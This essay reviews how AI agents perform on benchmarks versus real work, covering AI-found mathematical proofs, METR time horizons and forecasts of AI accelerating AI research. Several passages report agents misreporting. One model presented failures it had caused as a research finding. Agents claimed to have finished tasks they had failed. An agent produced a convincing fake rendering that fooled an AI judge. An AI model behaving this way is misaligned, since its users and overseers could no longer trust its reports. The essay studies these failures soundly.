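Real work differs from benchmarks in several ways, and most studies change more than one of them at once. One is that an agent may not know something that everyone in the office knows. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) gives an example from a benchmark of tax work, in which a woman who moved out of her flat in August 2024 asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly answers that either date preserves a tax break that excludes up to $250,000 of gains, but doesn't mention that she will lose it if the sale is delayed past August 2027. A good adviser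 would have warned her about the deadline without being asked.

The Remote Labor Index largely rules out missing context as a cause of failure, because the professional who did each project supplied the brief and files, and no project requires talking to the client. The best agent still failed 84% of the projects. When Scale Labs examined failures by early agents, 45.6% involved poor quality and 35.7% involved incomplete work, such as truncated videos, which more background information would not have fixed.

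Real work also tends to have vaguer goals than benchmarks do. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on regular work at Epoch AI, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on open-ended ones. When Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. The same model had scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

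Models do much better when someone else has defined the task precisely. Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, gave 12 junior accountants simplified versions of four tasks from Mercor's accounting benchmark. They scored about 37% on average, and most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts, each in under ten minutes. The Epoch and accounting results suggest that vague goals lower performance, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to show by how much. Giving the same agents the same job with complete and with incomplete instructions would isolate the effect.

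Work that is hard to check causes trouble for the agent and for whoever trains it. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it to match human grades of earlier agents. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human graders accepted 6.3%. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this. A developer who used such a judge in reinforcement learning would reward the agent for producing convincing fakes.

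Agents also misjudge their own work. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, which covers office tasks that span several applications, reports that agents said they had finished the task in 72% to 91% of the failures it analysed, depending on the model. An employer who cannot rely on such reports has to check everything, which uses up some of the time saved.

Small errors can also add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, and one mistake ruins the result, it completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. At 99% per step, it would finish a 100-step task only 37% of the time. Success falls with task length in software work, which is why METR can summarise a model's ability there as a time horizon. But the Center for AI Safety found that success rates in the Remote Labor Index stayed level or rose slightly as projects got longer. The time a person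 needs for a project may be a poor guide to how hard it is for an agent, since agents can produce digital art in minutes but struggle to transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly. Accumulated errors therefore explain failures in software better than failures in freelance work generally.

Slow adoption cannot explain failures in any of these tests, because the researchers gave the agents the work directly, but it could help explain why the economy has changed less than benchmark scores have. *A New Report Reveals Why Robots Aren't Taking Your Job Anytime Soon* (Potts, 2026) describes research by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that found less use of AI at work than the industry's claims would suggest. Poor quality may itself slow adoption. Hong and colleagues point out that an employee whose work met 65% of the criteria would have to redo it, so a firm may have good reason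 to delay adopting AI.

### The comparison with robots trained in simulation

The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) traces much of the gap between benchmark scores and performance in real work to how companies train their models. His article, *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, starts from the "sim-to-real gap", the loss of skill when a robot trained in simulation moves to the real world. The company Figure taught a robot to walk in simulation, and the real robot then walked without further adjustment. Hammering a nail is much harder to teach this way because the hammer shifts in the robot's hand, whereas a floor stays still. If the simulated forces are slightly wrong, the robot can learn a grip that fails on a real hammer.

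Lee thinks training in programming and mathematics closely matches the real task, because a programming language has exact rules and the proof language Lean lets a computer check mathematical arguments. Most office jobs involve other people, whose behaviour companies don't know how to simulate, so training matches them less closely. Lee therefore doubts the widespread forecasts that AI will begin to cause massive disruption in other professions in 2027 or 2028.

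This explains why progress has been so uneven, and it fits the finding that models do best on clearly defined tasks. But METR's study of maintainers suggests that the gap is larger than Lee allows even in programming, where maintainers judge code by standards less exact than the rules of Python.

Lee's forecast also assumes that skills learned in simulation don't transfer far. Recent results in robotics, the source of the comparison, count against that assumption. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), published less than three weeks after Lee's article, reports that language models now rank first and second on its index of robot-control benchmarks, ahead of every system designed for robots. On precision tasks, the leaders made no measurable progress in the year to August 2026, but over the next three months the leading system's odds of success rose 21-fold. The tests existed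 throughout, so the improvement probably came from more capable general models, though their developers may also have trained them on robotics. Most tasks with real robots remain unsolved, and the robots are slow.

### Revenue and heavy use in software

Customers' spending is evidence that AI systems are useful outside tests. Parekh estimates the revenue of two leading AI companies at over $150 billion in 2026 and expects it to double in 2027. The 2026 estimate looks high for a calendar year, since OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter, but OpenAI's revenue that quarter was almost three times what it had been a year earlier. Few businesses would keep increasing their spending this quickly on systems that could only pass tests.

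Spending on models is concentrated in coding, where work is easiest to check. Parekh attributes perhaps half of the revenue to coding, which has tens of millions of users, and the rest to hundreds of millions of people doing everything else, as one would expect if models were much more valuable in software. Lee observes that programmers increasingly describe the code they want and leave agents to write it.

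Revenue doesn't measure how often an agent's work is good enough to use without repairs. A lawyer may gladly pay for a draft that needs an hour of corrections. Strong sales are therefore compatible with an automation rate of 15.8%, and with AI improving productivity statistics "only slightly, if at all", as Barton puts it.

### Whether the gap is closing

The gap is closing in several kinds of work. Models' automation rate on freelance projects rose sixfold in less than a year. Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from their test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the two newest models and four others, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee overall.

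Some of this progress came without a benchmark for developers to aim at. Barton also ran older models on the accounting tasks. GPT-4o scored close to 0%, o3 passed the accountants' average in the spring of 2025, and GPT-5 reached about 69%. Barton called the accounting benchmark recent in October 2026, so OpenAI probably did not train those models for it. Similarly, 230 of the 240 freelance projects are private, and many are in architecture, design and video, where Mercor's map shows only about a third of occupations covered.

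The gains may not have come from transfer, because AI developers buy private training for many professions. Foody says that Mercor uses the same network of experts for evaluation and for training models. OpenAI could have had accounting exercises long before a public accounting benchmark existed. The results are good evidence that progress doesn't require a public benchmark, but weaker evidence that it extends to work for which nobody has built training. There is little public evidence either way for the 715 occupations marked as uncovered on Mercor's map.

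## Results on open problems and in AI research

Benchmark questions have known answers, so a model may have learned those answers, or very similar ones, during training. A model that solves an open problem, which has no known answer, has applied its skills beyond the questions it practised on, although the problem may still resemble them. During 2026, AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Companies also use AI in AI research, where a gain in general capability could help improve the next model.

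### From FrontierMath to unsolved problems

The writer Benjamin Todd predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, by the end of 2026. Todd reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that they reached 94% by September. Practice on similar problems could explain part of that rise, but it could not give models the answer to an unsolved problem.

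In September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems with a $1 million prize each. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, the model proved that the equations mathematicians use to study moving fluids are fatally flawed. Rumours about the proof's origins had circulated among mathematicians, and OpenAI denied all the allegations. The model also had human work to draw on, such as the 2013 simulations, described in Quanta Magazine, in which two researchers, Hou and Luo, looked for a way that a related set of equations could break down.

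A new algorithm then refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for $n$ variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination takes about $2^n$ steps. Faster methods existed, but the hypothesis held that for some constant $\delta > 0$, no method could solve every case in fewer than $2^{\delta n}$ steps. The new algorithm needs only $2^{o(n)}$ steps, so the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of $n$ as $n$ grows. Many proofs that other problems are hard assumed the hypothesis, so they no longer show that those problems are hard.

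OpenAI released its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on October 26 with a machine-checked proof. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic posted a separate refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. Two companies' models refuted the hypothesis in the same month, so a lucky guess by one system is an unlikely explanation.

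### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function. For complex numbers $s$ with a real part above 1,

$$\zeta(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n^s} = \prod_{p\ \text{prime}} \frac{1}{1-p^{-s}}$$

and mathematicians extend the function to other values of $s$. The product on the right runs over the prime numbers, so the function carries information about how they are distributed. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the hypothesis places every zero of the function on the line where the real part of $s$ is ½. This keeps the number of primes up to $x$ within roughly $\sqrt{x}\log x$ of a known estimate.

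In August, an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The model failed, but Anthropic reported that the model had raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. By mid-October, an AI system had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that all the zeros lie at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had worked through that proof, which they had not done for other recent AI proofs.

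On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis. The proof, found with Claude, is 17 million lines long and written in the proof language Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, estimates that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, explains that Alpöge did not publish an ordinary paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

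A day later, the people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four checks:

1. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code is exactly Mathlib's statement.
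4. Several independent programs checked the exported proof. Two of these come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

The grading of SWE-bench and the Remote Labor Index left some room for dispute about whether the work was good. These checks leave practically none, but they do not explain the argument. On November 25, Claude, Luke Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length, which also passed every check. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Rubinstein provides a 265-page guide for human readers, but it relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove. Mathematicians therefore know that the hypothesis is true but do not yet fully understand why.

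### How much people contributed

The human share of the work varied greatly. Torres cites Quanta's Konstantin Kakaes, who contrasted Alpöge's months of expert guidance with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

In the announcement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge describes setting the direction, which was to combine two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, and guiding Claude to a comparable situation in the real problem. Near the end, Claude "far outpaced" Alpöge. For a sum of length $X$, for example, Claude proposed chaining one construction about $\sqrt{X}$ times, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. The proof is strong evidence that Claude can contribute original ideas, but weaker evidence that it could have found the route alone.

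The proof also drew on an earlier AI result, a mathematical tool that OpenAI announced on October 6. Alpöge's timeline runs from that announcement to the finished proof on November 16. The earlier result made the proof easier, much as a record of earlier edits helped agents whose weights stayed fixed. But the benefit came through a published idea that any mathematician could have used. Mathematicians have always built on earlier results in this way, and such progress doesn't require any model to become a faster learner.

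Counting solved problems can mislead because companies rarely publish their failures. OpenAI's 377 results would be a 38% success rate if its models attempted 1,000 problems, but under 1% if they attempted 50,000. Models might also succeed mainly on problems that happen to suit them. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, considers the Riemann hypothesis different because people had named it in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Selection is therefore a much less convincing explanation for the Riemann result than for the 377.

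### Mathematics as one checkable subject

A sceptic can accept these results and still regard mathematics as a special case, because a program can check mathematical arguments. A model can try many arguments and keep those that pass, and a developer can reward the same behaviour in training. When Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in AI progress, it found one in three measures, mainly of programming and mathematics, but not in a fourth, WeirdML V2. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at that test's format, though the test had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

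Success on an open problem also did not guarantee success on simpler tasks, as GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games showed in July.

The solved problems involve fluid equations, logic and prime numbers, which require different knowledge and techniques, so a narrow trick for one kind of proof cannot explain them all. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind these results to extend much further, to "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. The mathematical results don't show whether this would happen through transfer, where a model trained on mathematics is already better at other testable work, or through coverage, where developers have to repeat the same kind of training in every field.

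### Physics calculations and a simulated robot

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested models on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra gave the right final answer to 49, for less than $3 each on average. Allowing for the small number of questions, its success rate on problems of this kind is probably above 89%.

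The model could not have found the solutions in its training data, because nobody had published them. Several of its answers also contradicted the human solutions and turned out to be right, whereas a model that had memorised those solutions would have repeated their mistakes. However, physics is close to mathematics, and these were well-defined problems with a single correct answer. A developer could have trained a model on thousands of similar calculations, in which case the result would show transfer between closely related problems.

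Controlling a robot is very different from writing a proof. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. This is far too unreliable for most practical uses, but striking for a model not built specifically for robots. It also fits the language models' lead in Playground's index of robot-control benchmarks.

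Outsiders cannot tell how much relevant practice the model had. OpenAI released the model in the same month as the test results, so training on these exact tasks is unlikely, but OpenAI may have trained it in other robot simulators. Researchers could learn more by changing the robot's proportions or the strength of gravity. A model that relied on practised movements should then do much worse, while one that worked out each movement from the robot's current state should recover quickly.

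### METR's time horizons

AI research is the most important testable field for the question of compounding. METR tracks relevant abilities with a measure called the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person needs for the task, not the time the model takes. METR times people on many tasks, most of them in software, and fits a curve to each model's results. If $t$ is the human time for a task and $h$ is the model's horizon, the chance of success is

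$$P = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 4 hours and $\beta = 1$, a model would complete 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. A long horizon therefore does not mean that the model is reliable on tasks of that length.

The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which would make them ten times longer in a year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

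METR needed the harder tasks because models had almost saturated the old ones. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours). Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she thought this was much too low. The 27 hours reported in November is close to her original forecast, though the comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

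The trend has held up better under reanalysis than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. METR may also have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could bias the trend itself.

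The same proportional increase in task length can require different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means some of the early growth in time horizons required little improvement in ability. That explanation does not apply to the growth since March 2025, which took place above the 2-to-30-minute range.

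### Research tasks that need judgement

A researcher also has to decide what is worth doing, and models are much weaker at this. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers score the proposals. None was useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so the weakness may not last. For now, this weakness supports the sceptic's objection, because skill at checkable research tasks has not brought equal skill at choosing or judging research.

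*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The benchmark figures are extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so extrapolation errors may account for part of the difference. Even so, a gap this large would be hard to explain if models handled everyday research as well as METR's well-defined tasks. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

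### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is a measure of progress that does not depend on a list of tasks. During pretraining, a model learns to predict each piece of text from the text before it. If it gives probability $p_i$ to the piece that actually comes next, its average loss over $N$ pieces is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI published the losses of its base models over several years on OpenAI's own code that they had not seen. A model that always gave the correct next piece of text a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 80% would have a loss of 0.22. From OpenAI's data, METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

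The acceleration is surprising because of the usual relation between loss and computing power. Researchers describe it with a scaling law,

$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + aC^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is the computing used in training, $L_{\infty}$ is the part of the loss that no amount of computing removes, and $a$ and $\alpha$ are constants. Suppose that each tenfold increase in computing removes 10% of the remaining reducible loss. If that loss starts at 1.00, it falls to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.73, so each step achieves less than the last. With computing growing at a steady rate, the loss should fall more and more slowly.

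Something else must therefore have changed. OpenAI may have expanded its computing much faster, found better training methods or improved its data. AI could have helped with any of these, but the loss record cannot show how much, because it contains only the results, not their causes. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which places the largest effect in the future.

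The falling loss on unfamiliar code is some evidence that progress is general. Training in a spreadsheet environment would do little to help a model predict such code, so a collection of separately trained skills is a poor explanation for the improvement. But code is one of the subjects developers concentrate on, and the record does not show whether prediction of medical notes or contracts improved as quickly. A model can also predict text better because it knows more, without becoming better at learning in Chollet's sense.

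### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

METR looked for direct evidence inside Anthropic, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises its conclusions. METR concluded that capabilities there have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and then, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It thinks AI probably caused most of the speed-up, and it found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

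The public cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors, and that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate of the pace also relies on the ECI, which could have accelerated just as much if Anthropic had only begun adding separate skills faster. METR's judgement about the cause deserves weight because METR saw evidence that outsiders have not, but the figure of two is not enough on its own to show a feedback loop.

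A speed-up of this size would also not show that the loop can sustain itself. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates three stages. More capable AI provides more research labour, that labour adds to the total research effort, and the effort makes AI more capable. An invented example shows why the strength of the whole chain matters. A 1% gain in capability provides 4% more labour, but total effort rises by only 1% because experiments still have to wait for computing power. That effort improves capability by a further 0.5%. Each gain then leads to another half its size:

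$$1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + \dots = 2$$

AI has doubled the original gain, but further gains shrink toward zero. If the extra effort had improved capability by 1.2%, each gain would have been larger than the one before, and progress would have kept accelerating.

Davidson concludes that the METR report is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate until it produces superintelligence. The case for automation looks much stronger than Davidson had thought. A doubling of the pace of progress is also evidence against the view that extra labour is nearly useless when computing is scarce. But the shortage of computing could matter more later, and some new methods might emerge only in larger training runs.

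### Forecasts and their reasons

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All the forecasters in the update now think that AI capable of replacing the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance that it would come before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. That evidence is relevant, but Davidson's distinction applies to it, because an early speedup does not guarantee that the remaining research tasks will be as easy to automate.

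Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was the speed of progress in mathematics.

Some parts of AI research resemble mathematics more than others. A model can test a faster piece of code in minutes, and Rubinstein spent five hours on the most thorough check of the shortened Riemann proof. Testing a new pretraining method may require training a large model, which is slow and expensive. An AI system doing AI research could therefore have as many good ideas as one doing mathematics and still make slower progress, because it would find out less often which ideas work.

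In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), a debate on Patel's podcast, AI researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In a 2025 conversation with Patel, Erdil argued that AI research depends on computing and experiments as well as the number of researchers, so extra AI labour would not speed it up in proportion.

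These forecasts are about somewhat different events. AI could replace the best AI researchers years before it automated all work, so the gap between 2027 and 2040 makes the disagreement look larger than it is. The estimates for AI that surpasses human experts are more comparable, and even the low end of the AI Futures Project's range is well above Erdil's 20%, for a period that ends a year earlier.

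Recent experience supports the shorter forecasts, at least for tasks that a computer can check. Mowshowitz notes that a week before the Riemann proof, forecasters on the site Metaculus expected a resolution in about 2035, and as recently as July they expected it in the 2040s, though many of them do not keep their predictions up to date. This is weaker evidence about work that nobody can check quickly. Erdil's later date would become much harder to defend if progress kept accelerating while the computing available for experiments grew no faster than before.
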